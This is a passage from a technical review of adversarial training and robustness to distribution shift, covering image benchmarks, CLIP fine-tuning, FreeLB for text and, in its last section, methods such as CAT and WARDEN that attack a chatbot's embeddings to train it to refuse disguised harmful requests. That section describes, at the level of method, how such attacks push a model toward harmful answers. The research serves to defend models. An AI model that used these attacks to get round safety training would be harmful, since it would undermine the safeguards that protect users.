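The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because much of the difference comes from the kind of shift tested. Real blur degrades photographs much as artificial blur does, and relying less on texture helps with cartoons. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary sharp photographs that are only slightly harder than the originals, and neither kind of robustness obviously helps there.

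### A conflict between two benchmarks

Calian and colleagues' results for AdversarialAugment (AdA) show that robustness to corruptions can improve while accuracy on new photographs falls. With all four generators, AdA alone has an mCE of 75.03 on ImageNet-C and an accuracy of 61.30% on ImageNet-V2. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment greatly improves the mCE, to 62.90, but lowers accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to 57.57%.

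Lower clean accuracy probably explains most of this loss. If the odds on ImageNet-V2 stay in proportion to the clean odds, a fall of about 3 points in clean accuracy would produce it. AugMix and DeepAugment together lower the clean accuracy of Calian and colleagues' ordinary network by 3.3 points, from 74.88% to 71.57%, so the combination may have hardly changed effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. But for someone who expects new photographs of ordinary quality, the loss of accuracy matters whatever its cause, and mCE does not show it.

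### Why adversarial training can favour the background

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general, such as the link between cows and grass. Adversarial training does not necessarily weaken such links, because it makes a model rely less on patterns that small perturbations can disrupt, and spurious features can be robust to those perturbations.

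Suppose the texture of a cow's coat identifies it 95% of the time, but an attack that changes pixels by 4 brightness levels can reverse this cue. The green background identifies the cow 85% of the time, and turning it brown would take a change of 60 levels. A model trained in the ordinary way would rely mainly on the coat. A model trained against 4-level attacks would rely mainly on the background, because that cue survives the attack, and would have more trouble than the first model with a cow on a beach. Norm-bounded training can favour outlines, which help on sketches, but it can favour large patches of grass in the same way.

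Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse this effect in a linear model that predicts a number. The number depends only on core features, while spurious features are correlated with the core ones but have no influence of their own. All features and errors follow normal distributions. If the attacker may change the input by at most ε in the l_p norm, the model's expected loss is

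$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the ordinary mean squared error and θ is the list of weights. An attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q and will always push it away from the correct value, so an error of size |e| becomes |e| + ε‖θ‖_q. Squaring this and averaging gives the formula, because the average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.

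The norm ‖θ‖_q depends on the attack. For l1 attacks, which limit the total size of all changes, it is the largest absolute value of any weight. For l2 attacks, it is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and for l∞ attacks, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

This is why a model might spread its weight over a background cue. Suppose one core feature and one background cue almost always agree in training, so the model can use either or both. The table shows how far an attack with ε = 0.1 can move the model's prediction.

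| Weights on core feature and background cue | l1 attack | l2 attack | l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only: 1 and 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Even split: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Even split, background cue three times as large: 0.5 and 0.167 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

Under l1 and l2 attacks, using the background always reduces the damage, because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between two features. An l∞ attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so splitting the weight doesn't help unless the background cue has a larger scale. In that case a small weight is enough, and the same change to the input has less effect.

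The formula alone doesn't prove that adversarial training always increases reliance on the background. Moayeri and colleagues minimised it numerically for two core and three spurious features. With l1 and l2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the attack budget. With l∞ attacks, it grew only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlations between core and spurious features, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

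### Backgrounds in real and composite images

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained against l2 and l∞ attacks, with five perturbation budgets for each attack type.

The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet-9, which pastes objects from nine broad classes onto new backgrounds. One version takes the background from another picture of the same class, and the other takes it from a random picture. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a model depends on the background. Nine of the ten adversarially trained l2 models and five of the ten l∞ models had a larger drop than the ordinary networks. Accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value for the ResNet-50 trained with an l2 radius of 5, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

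Moayeri and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of the training examples show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. They kept each network's features and retrained only the final layer. When the backgrounds no longer matched the birds, all ten l2 models and six of the ten l∞ models lost more accuracy than their normally trained counterparts. In both tests the drop grew almost steadily with the attack budget, so the very small budgets that work best on corrupted images probably do much less harm.

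Another method is to add noise to either the object or its surroundings and compare the effects on accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten quite different classes, both l2 and l∞ adversarial training made models less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only l2 training did. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that backgrounds differ less between a thousand fine-grained classes than between ten broad ones. The background cue would then have a smaller scale, and in their theory l∞ training increases reliance only on large-scale cues.

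Their ObjectNet result is harder to interpret. Across the 20 models, accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant share of clean accuracy, while accuracy on ObjectNet was a smaller share in adversarially trained models than in ordinary ones. Moayeri and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training hurts when the shift breaks spurious correlations. But a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean lower effective robustness. In the example with halved odds, a model with 80% clean accuracy falls to 66.7%, which is 83% of its starting value, while a model with 60% falls to 42.9%, which is 71%. An ordinary model with low clean accuracy would therefore keep a smaller share too. ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so it is hard to attribute the result to the background alone.

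In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tested how a spurious correlation affects adversarial robustness. They gave CIFAR-10 images a slight colour tint, mostly red for five classes and green for the other five, and kept the same correlation in the test images. Making the tint more predictive raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy. The tint gave the network a cue that held up under attack, so high adversarial accuracy can come partly from a spurious correlation. That part of the accuracy would disappear on images without the correlation.

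### When the correlation is moderate

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that l∞ perturbations can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. They study a linear classifier with two classes and two features. The core feature always matches the label, while the spurious one matches it in, say, 95% of the training examples and half of the test examples. A feature's separability is the distance between the two classes on that feature, relative to the random spread within each class.

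To make the mathematics manageable, Wang and colleagues replace adversarial training with two stages. They train one classifier on clean data, use a single attack on it to alter the data, and train a new classifier on the altered data. They prove an equation for the best linear classifier at the second stage and derive its accuracy on each group of test examples. Using a small attack budget of 0.01, they then solve the equation numerically for many combinations of separability and correlation.

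As a simple example with a much larger attack, suppose both features average 2 in one class and −2 in the other where the correlation holds. The clean classifier gives the core feature a weight of 2 and the spurious one a weight of 1, because the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. An l∞ attack of 0.5 moves both averages from 2 to 1.5. An l2 attack of the same total length moves them in proportion to the weights, to about 1.37 for the core feature and 1.68 for the spurious one. The spurious feature is then the clearer signal in the altered data, so the new classifier relies on it more.

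The l∞ attack can even help if the core feature is easier to separate. If the averages are 3 for the core feature and 1 for the spurious one, the attack leaves 2.5 and 0.5, so the core feature goes from three to five times as large as the spurious one. If the spurious feature is stronger, the attack increases its relative size instead.

The numerical results of Wang and colleagues follow this pattern. Adversarial training with either l2 or l∞ perturbations lowers accuracy on the balanced test data when the spurious correlation is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core feature. Training with l∞ perturbations raises accuracy over a broad range of separabilities when the correlation is moderate, but when it is severe, accuracy rises only if the core feature is easier to separate. Training with l2 perturbations produces no consistent gain.

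Experiments with full adversarial training, in which the attack changes at every step, gave similar results. But all the experiments used artificial data with two numbers per example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, so the theory can't yet be used to determine whether a cow or its meadow is the more separable feature in a collection of photographs. The findings are also in some tension with results on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues found that l2 training did slightly better than l∞ training on ImageNet-100's corruptions, even though l2 training is more likely to increase reliance on backgrounds.

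### Adversarial accuracy on shifted data

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that resist attacks on their usual test images still resist them when the images change. They tested 706 models, of which 187 came from RobustBench or other published work and the rest were their own. Most of the 706 were trained against l∞ or l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, or l∞ attacks on ImageNet.

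The benchmark has two parts. The first shifts the data but keeps the kind of attack used in training. Its 23 shifts are 15 common corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The second part uses six new attacks on unshifted data, including larger pixel changes, a different norm, colour changes and small spatial distortions.

Adversarial accuracy fell sharply in both parts. These are the average drops in percentage points.

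| Training | Shifted data | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 27 | 22 |

The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same under distribution shift. For CIFAR-10 models with l∞ training, a linear fit to adversarial accuracy on the standard test set explained 99% of the variation in adversarial accuracy on natural shifts and 98% on corruptions. For natural shifts, the line has a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of −6.3. By this fit, a model with 50% adversarial accuracy on the standard test set would keep about 26% and a model with 70% would keep about 39%, so a 20-point improvement shrinks to about 13 points.

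The linear trend is less reliable for some shifts and methods. One model lost 46 points of adversarial accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. For attacks not based on an l_p norm, the trend explained only 62% of the variation. Li and colleagues extend the ImageNet trend to predict that current training methods can reach at most 43% adversarial accuracy on shifted data. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that improving adversarial accuracy on standard photographs won't be enough to make models robust on shifted data.

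These figures measure accuracy under attack, but the benchmark also shows that a model can have good out-of-distribution accuracy without high adversarial accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model that Kireev and colleagues trained to handle corruptions classified 80.4% of the shifted images correctly without an attack, compared with 79.1% for the best of the leading l∞-trained models listed beside it. Under attack, the corruption model scored only 0.16%, even on the usual test images.

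### Unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark they have since expanded. It measures a model's accuracy against adversarial attacks that weren't used in its training. The current version has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and eight form the main test. The snow attack, for example, uses gradients to adjust the brightness of individual snowflakes until the classifier fails. Other attacks bend the image, overlay coloured polygons or optimise the damage from JPEG compression. The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength.

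Here are five of the ten models in their baseline comparison, with accuracies in per cent. ConvNeXt is a newer type of convolutional network.

| Model | Clean | l∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Snow | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, l∞ radius 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, l2 radius 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
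| ConvNeXt-base, l∞ radius 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge, ordinary | 86.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 24.3 |

Adversarial training gives ResNet-50 some but uneven protection against attacks it didn't train on. About two fifths of the gain from l2 training comes from the JPEG attack alone, and the polygon attack still succeeds almost every time. This training also lowers clean accuracy by 20 points.

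An ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-huge does better on UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, even though a standard l∞ attack reduces its accuracy to zero. It is a much larger network, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it does support Kaufmann and colleagues' conclusion that resistance to l∞ attacks and resistance to unforeseen attacks are different properties. The correlation between the two scores across all ten models is only about 0.4, though ten selected models are too few for a reliable estimate.

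*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, notes that researchers know little about which new attacks a given defence will resist. It also cites work in which stronger regularisation, which penalises unstable outputs more heavily during training, improved robustness to unforeseen attacks but lowered accuracy on clean inputs. Natural shifts are similarly difficult because nobody can list them all in advance.

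### Changing the perturbation set

One could reply that these results mostly reflect the limits of small norm-bounded perturbations. A meadow is a robust cue only because the attack can't change it much. If the attack could recolour the whole background, the meadow would become a fragile cue, and training would discourage the model from relying on it.

Making norm-bounded perturbations larger is a poor way to achieve this, because it lowers clean accuracy and worsens results on the background tests. A better search does not solve the problem either. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' improved methods did worse than ordinary training on both sets of newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs they tested.

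Structured perturbations are more promising. PyramidAT's coarse tiles can shift large areas by up to 120 brightness levels. PyramidAT's gains on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are the best evidence so far that adversarial training can help with new photographs, but ObjectNet doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Running the ImageNet-9 test on networks trained with PyramidAT would show whether they rely less on the background.

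Gokhale and colleagues addressed a misleading correlation directly by searching over named properties, but only in computer-drawn pictures, and the user had to know beforehand which properties might mislead the model. With photographs, people often discover the misleading cue only after the model has failed.

Domain-wise adversarial training instead uses one perturbation for each domain, which is a group of training images from a common source, such as one camera or one hospital. With E domains, the objective is

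$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\;\max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_e}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta_e,y)\big]$$

where 𝒟ₑ is the distribution of images in domain e and δₑ is the perturbation that all of them share. A separate attack on each photograph can erase the texture of one particular cow. A shared perturbation can't be tailored in this way, so it has less power to destroy the features that identify individual objects. It can still change what a whole collection has in common, such as a colour cast or a typical background. The hope is that training will then discourage reliance on the source's peculiarities and leave the core features alone.

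The method requires training data divided into domains, which ImageNet doesn't provide. Chiang and colleagues' universal pattern is close to the method's single-domain case, although it adds a clean term and the pyramid structure. With only one domain, the search can't use differences between domains, so the pattern's small gain on ImageNet-V2 is little evidence of whether separate perturbations for each domain would reduce reliance on misleading correlations.

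## Does adversarial training still help large pretrained models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Many current vision models learn from far more images, collected from the web. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists models whose training sets range from 1.2 million images for a ResNet-50 to 5 billion for a version of CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions. With billions of images, ordinary training may already provide much of the robustness people hoped to get from adversarial training.

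### What web images already contain

A pencil sketch is out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet because ImageNet's makers rejected such pictures, but web collections don't exclude them. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital defects. They also cite work by Mayilvahanan and others showing that test sets defined by style, such as drawings, overlap with LAION-400M.

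A web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R could therefore mean that it generalises well, or only that it trained on similar pictures. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One replaces each tile of a photograph with a small picture of a similar colour. Another redraws the photograph as bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. Their benchmark, LAION-C, has about 131,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as cat and boat.

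LAION-C is less similar to LAION's images than ImageNet-C is, with a Fréchet inception distance of about 70 compared with about 40. Models also score much lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions so that either people or a base-sized vision transformer did no better than chance, and a distortion can be that hard because it destroys the object, even if it is familiar.

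The distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify most of them. A very large CLIP-based transformer averaged 57% accuracy over the six distortions. After fine-tuning on images with the same distortions, it averaged 88%, and its accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. A large part of the difficulty therefore comes from unfamiliarity with the distortions, which training on them can greatly reduce.

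Exposure to similar distortions during training can't fully explain the success of web-trained models. The best ones matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on most of LAION-C, although people still did better when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. Li and colleagues think the models had probably never seen these distortions. They also suspect that the models use background pixels, which would help on this test but hurt when an object appears against an unusual background, such as a cow on a beach.

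Pretraining on web pages will not cover every distribution shift, however many pages are used. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) gives the example of medical images, which vary with the patients, the imaging protocol and the equipment.

### The 2022 records and later models

The records that PyramidAT and Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT) set in 2022, for models trained without extra data, are now mainly of historical interest. The table compares DAT's largest model with three versions of CLIP. The CLIP figures come from *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). CLIP classifies "zero-shot", by comparing a picture with a text description of each class and picking the closest. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and ΔCLIP is Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained version. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

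| Model | Adversarial training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-Huge with DAT | Yes | 87.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large, 336 pixels | No | 76.6 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 61.0 |
| OpenCLIP, large | No | 72.8 | 46.5 | 84.9 | 59.6 |
| ΔCLIP, huge, 336 pixels | Yes | 74.8 | 46.1 | 91.3 | 68.3 |

OpenAI's CLIP had no adversarial training and never trained on ImageNet's labels. It is 10 points less accurate than DAT's model on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 23 points more accurate on renditions and 11 points more accurate on sketches. Training on hundreds of millions of varied pictures evidently helped more with renditions and sketches than improving the search for perturbations of ImageNet photographs.

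Of the models compared here, the adversarially trained ΔCLIP nevertheless scores highest on renditions and sketches. Adversarial training may not be the reason, because ΔCLIP is also larger than the other two CLIP models and was trained on more images. The comparison also leaves out newer models such as SigLIP 2. On ImageNet-A, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained without adversarial training, scores more than 30 points higher than ΔCLIP.

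ImageNet-C has become less useful for comparing leading models. Li and colleagues found that average accuracy on it stays near or above 60% even as the corruptions become more severe. Scores on a 16-class version have levelled off, while the same models' scores on LAION-C differ widely.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

Researchers still regard adversarial training as a possible route to robustness in large pretrained models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, lists it among the methods for out-of-distribution generalisation, along with data augmentation, label smoothing and model ensembles.

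Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the training objective has to change. AdvXL, the method behind the one-billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, uses CLIP's contrastive loss. Take a batch of n images and their captions, and let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the features of image i and those of caption j. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

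The first term is small when each image is closest to its own caption, and the second is small when each caption is closest to its own image. The number τ, which the model learns, controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. Adversarial training then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,\,\text{captions})\Big]$$

where θ contains only the image encoder's weights. AdvXL takes a text encoder that has already trained on ordinary data and keeps it fixed.

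Suppose a batch contains a panda and a parachute, and τ is 0.1. The panda photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the parachute's. The model gives the correct caption a probability of 88%, and the panda's loss in the first term is 0.13. If the attack moves both similarities to 0.2, the probability drops to 50% and the loss rises to 0.69.

Adversarial training on billions of images would normally take too much computation, so AdvXL divides training into a long first stage, with shrunken images and one or two attack steps, and a short second stage, with full-sized images and three steps. In a test on ImageNet, shrinking the images to 112 pixels cut the computation to a quarter and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and adversarial accuracy by 2.0. For the largest models, using full-sized images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much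 computation as the two stages did.

The next table shows how accuracy (in per cent) changes with the amount of data. All the networks also trained on ImageNet, and the attack uses 20 PGD steps with a radius of 4/255.

| Network | Additional images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | None | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, same training length | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 77.2 | 58.3 |
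| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 83.3 | 68.2 |

DataComp-1B is a filtered web collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images. Clean and adversarial accuracy rise together, which fits the view that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy partly because it needs more data. The second row is the best evidence for this because only the data changed. Larger networks also need the extra data. On ImageNet alone, ViT-H/14 was 0.2 points better under attack than ViT-L/16, but with ImageNet-21K it was 2.2 points better.

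These experiments don't include networks trained on the same data without adversarial training, so we don't know how much adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy. The main results also cover only ordinary photographs and attacks on them, not blurred photographs or drawings.

### Starting from a trained network

An approach that takes less compute is to start adversarial training from a network already trained on clean images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tried this with several small networks. For a ViT-S whose first layer they had replaced with a short series of convolutions, starting from clean-trained weights raised clean accuracy from 62.8% to 71.2% and accuracy under an l∞ attack from 34.4% to 44.3%. It also made heavy data augmentation possible, but a ConvNeXt that started from random weights failed to train with such augmentation.

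Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K brought no further benefit. The advantage therefore seems to come more from an easier start to a difficult optimisation problem than from learning more about images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, found that the loss oscillated when they scaled up adversarial training on ImageNet with generated images, and that this led to overfitting.

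### Fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial examples

TeCoA and FARE adversarially fine-tune OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet photographs. TeCoA alters each photograph to confuse the model, then trains the model to match the altered photograph with the text for its correct class. FARE uses no labels and trains the image encoder to give an altered photograph nearly the same features that the original CLIP gave the clean one.

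Wang and colleagues tested versions of both with radii of 2/255 and 4/255. The last column shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images under an l∞ attack of 4/255. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | ObjectNet | Sketch | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, large | 75.5 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 68.9 | 59.6 | – |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 40.6 | 85.5 | 53.4 | 59.7 | 17.4 |
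| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 23.7 | 80.2 | 43.9 | 56.7 | 35.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 32.5 | 80.1 | 47.6 | 58.4 | 35.7 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 19.8 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 42.5 |

The original 336-pixel CLIP classifies no images correctly under this attack, so both methods greatly improve adversarial robustness. However, they sharply reduce accuracy under natural shift. With a radius of 2/255, TeCoA raises accuracy by almost 5 points on ImageNet but lowers it by 21 points on ObjectNet and 38 on ImageNet-A, so its effective robustness has clearly fallen.

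Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on a dataset as narrow as ImageNet makes the model forget some of what it learned from the web. Ordinary fine-tuning could do this too, and the comparison doesn't include a CLIP model fine-tuned on clean ImageNet photographs. FARE offers a partial check, because its two versions differ mainly in perturbation radius. Raising the radius from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers accuracy by 17 points on ImageNet-A and 9.5 on ObjectNet, but by less than 4 on ImageNet. So the adversarial examples must cause a good part of the damage.

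Adversarial fine-tuning does less harm to CLIP's accuracy on sketches, but it never produces a clear gain. FARE at the smaller radius is as accurate on sketches as the original CLIP, and even the strongest fine-tuning lowers accuracy by only about 5 points. PyramidAT without matched Dropout showed a similar pattern, with good results on sketches and poor ones on ImageNet-A.

### Adversarial training from the start

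Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP adversarially from scratch on DataComp-1B instead of fine-tuning a pretrained model. They combined the contrastive loss above with a captioning loss, and used a mixture of original and machine-generated captions. They trained on about 5.1 billion image samples at 112 pixels, then 512 million at 224 and 128 million at 336. The number of attack steps rose from two to three to four across these stages, and the attack radius doubled to 8/255 in the last one.

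ΔCLIP classifies 60.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly under attack, compared with 42.5% for the best TeCoA model. It is also far more accurate than any of the fine-tuned models on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Training on varied images therefore removes much of the damage that adversarial fine-tuning causes.

It is harder to tell whether adversarial training made ΔCLIP better than ordinary training would have. ΔCLIP beats OpenCLIP by 9 points on sketches, 6 on renditions and 3 on ObjectNet, and matches it on ImageNet-A. But OpenCLIP is smaller and was trained on LAION-400M. A closer comparison is CLIPA-v2 (2023), an ordinarily trained model of about the same size that used DataComp-1B. It reached 81.1% on ImageNet, about 6 points above ΔCLIP's 74.8%. The two training runs differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, even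 with a billion images.

ΔCLIP does unusually well under attack on shifted images. Its accuracy averages about 51% over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, whereas the trend in *OODRobustBench* implied a ceiling of 43% for current methods. The test sets and attacks differ, so this result doesn't directly refute that ceiling. ΔCLIP's highest score, 81.5%, is on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects. Such images are plentiful on the web and may not be a shift for this model.

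The adversarially trained models do much worse than ordinary CLIP models on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures. The three ordinary models score between 61% and 63%, while ΔCLIP scores 37.8% and the TeCoA and FARE models score 18% to 26%. A loss of sensitivity to texture is a doubtful explanation for ΔCLIP's low score, because ΔCLIP scores 60.0% on a benchmark of close-up textures, about the same as OpenCLIP. It might still explain the TeCoA and FARE scores, since fields and forests seen from above have few distinctive outlines.

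### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer, also use image encoders like CLIP to process the picture. Wang and colleagues built versions of one such model, LLaVA, with different encoders. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the version with the original CLIP scored 76.6 and the one with ΔCLIP scored 75.9, while the versions with FARE and TeCoA scored 67.8 and 62.9. The FARE and TeCoA versions also more often reported objects that weren't in the picture.

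The order changes on VizWiz, whose photographs and questions come from people with impaired vision. There TeCoA scored 55.7, FARE 55.4, the original CLIP 54.1 and ΔCLIP 52.2. The photographs are often blurred or badly framed, so the higher scores of TeCoA and FARE may be a small sign of robustness to real defects. But many of the questions can't be answered from the photograph, and a model that picks up less visual detail may score higher just by answering "unanswerable" more often. TeCoA and FARE lead the original CLIP by less than 2 points, which is too little to show which explanation is right.

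Wang and colleagues then added a second round of adversarial training, in which the attack alters the picture to make the model predict the wrong next word. With the ΔCLIP encoder and a training radius of 8/255, accuracy on VQAv2 under an attack of that size rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.5%. The clean figures come from a slightly different evaluation than the one above. The same training with the original CLIP encoder produced an unusable model.

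### Adversarial training for text

An attack can't change words by tiny amounts the way it can change pixels, because there is nothing halfway between "good" and "bad" that a person could type. But language models first turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attack can change those numbers gradually. The base version of BERT uses 768 numbers per piece, so an attack on a 20-piece sentence can adjust 15,360 values.

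The best-known method of this kind for language understanding is *FreeLB*, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), which adapts free adversarial training to text. Here, X denotes the embeddings of a sentence and δ denotes the changes to them. For each batch, FreeLB takes these steps.

1. Add a small random change δ₀ to the embeddings.
2. Run the model on X + δ₀ and compute the loss and its gradients with respect to both the weights and the perturbation.
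3. Store the gradient for the weights without applying it.
4. Move the perturbation a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if its total length exceeds ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are K stored gradients.
6. Average the stored gradients and update the weights once.

The update therefore uses

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,X+\delta_t,\,y)$$

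Standard PGD training updates the weights using only the gradient at the final perturbation, while FreeLB uses the gradients from every step of the search. Unlike free adversarial training, FreeLB keeps the weights fixed until the search ends, so every step attacks the same model. It also keeps the same Dropout mask throughout, much as PyramidAT later did with images. With three search steps (K = 3), fine-tuning takes about three times the usual computation.

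FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa, a larger and better-trained model, from 88.5 to 88.8. FreeLB also achieved the best single-model scores at the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, with 85.44% on the easy part and 67.75% on the hard part.

These are gains in ordinary accuracy, which norm-bounded training rarely produces for images. Mao and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial changes to text can resemble typing errors, but this doesn't fit FreeLB, because the embeddings FreeLB alters generally no longer correspond to any word. A simpler possibility is that a large model can overfit small task datasets, and the perturbations limit this. The smaller gain for RoBERTa would fit that explanation, but its higher starting score also left less room to improve.

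Most GLUE test sets come from the same sources as their training sets, so these scores don't measure robustness to unfamiliar text. Yi and colleagues' tests of BERT come closer because they changed the kind of text between training and testing, but the results were mixed. This evidence is too limited to support a general conclusion about text, and BERT is very small by current standards.

### Training language models to resist harmful requests

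Adversarial training of today's large language models usually aims instead to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests even when someone rewords or disguises them. Searching for such rewordings word by word during training is slow, so Xhonneux and others (2024) search through embeddings, as FreeLB does.

Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses examples that each contain a harmful request x, a desired response y such as a refusal, and a harmful response ŷ. If f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, the loss is

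$$L=\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)$$

The attack adjusts δ to make the harmful response more likely, and training makes the refusal more likely despite δ. Training also uses a separate set of ordinary requests to keep the model from refusing everything. The CAPO variant omits them and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. MixAT, from 2025, adds some attacks that change actual words.

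Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, point out that all three average the loss over the examples, so a few dangerous failures can disappear among many successes. Their addition, WARDEN, gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. It chooses the worst weighting Q that stays close to the equal weighting Pₙ:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\le\epsilon}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\Big\}$$

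The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how unequal the weighting is, and κ is a small extra penalty that keeps training stable. WARDEN uses a form of distributionally robust optimisation that only reweights existing examples, so the embedding attack creates the new ones.

The inner problem has a convenient solution. It equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}$$

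so the search over all weightings becomes a search for one number, λ. Each example's weight in the update is proportional to e^{L/(λ+κ)}. Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 2 and 4. If λ + κ is 10, their weights are 29%, 32% and 39%, which is close to a plain average. If λ + κ is 1, they are 4%, 11% and 84%, and the hardest example dominates.

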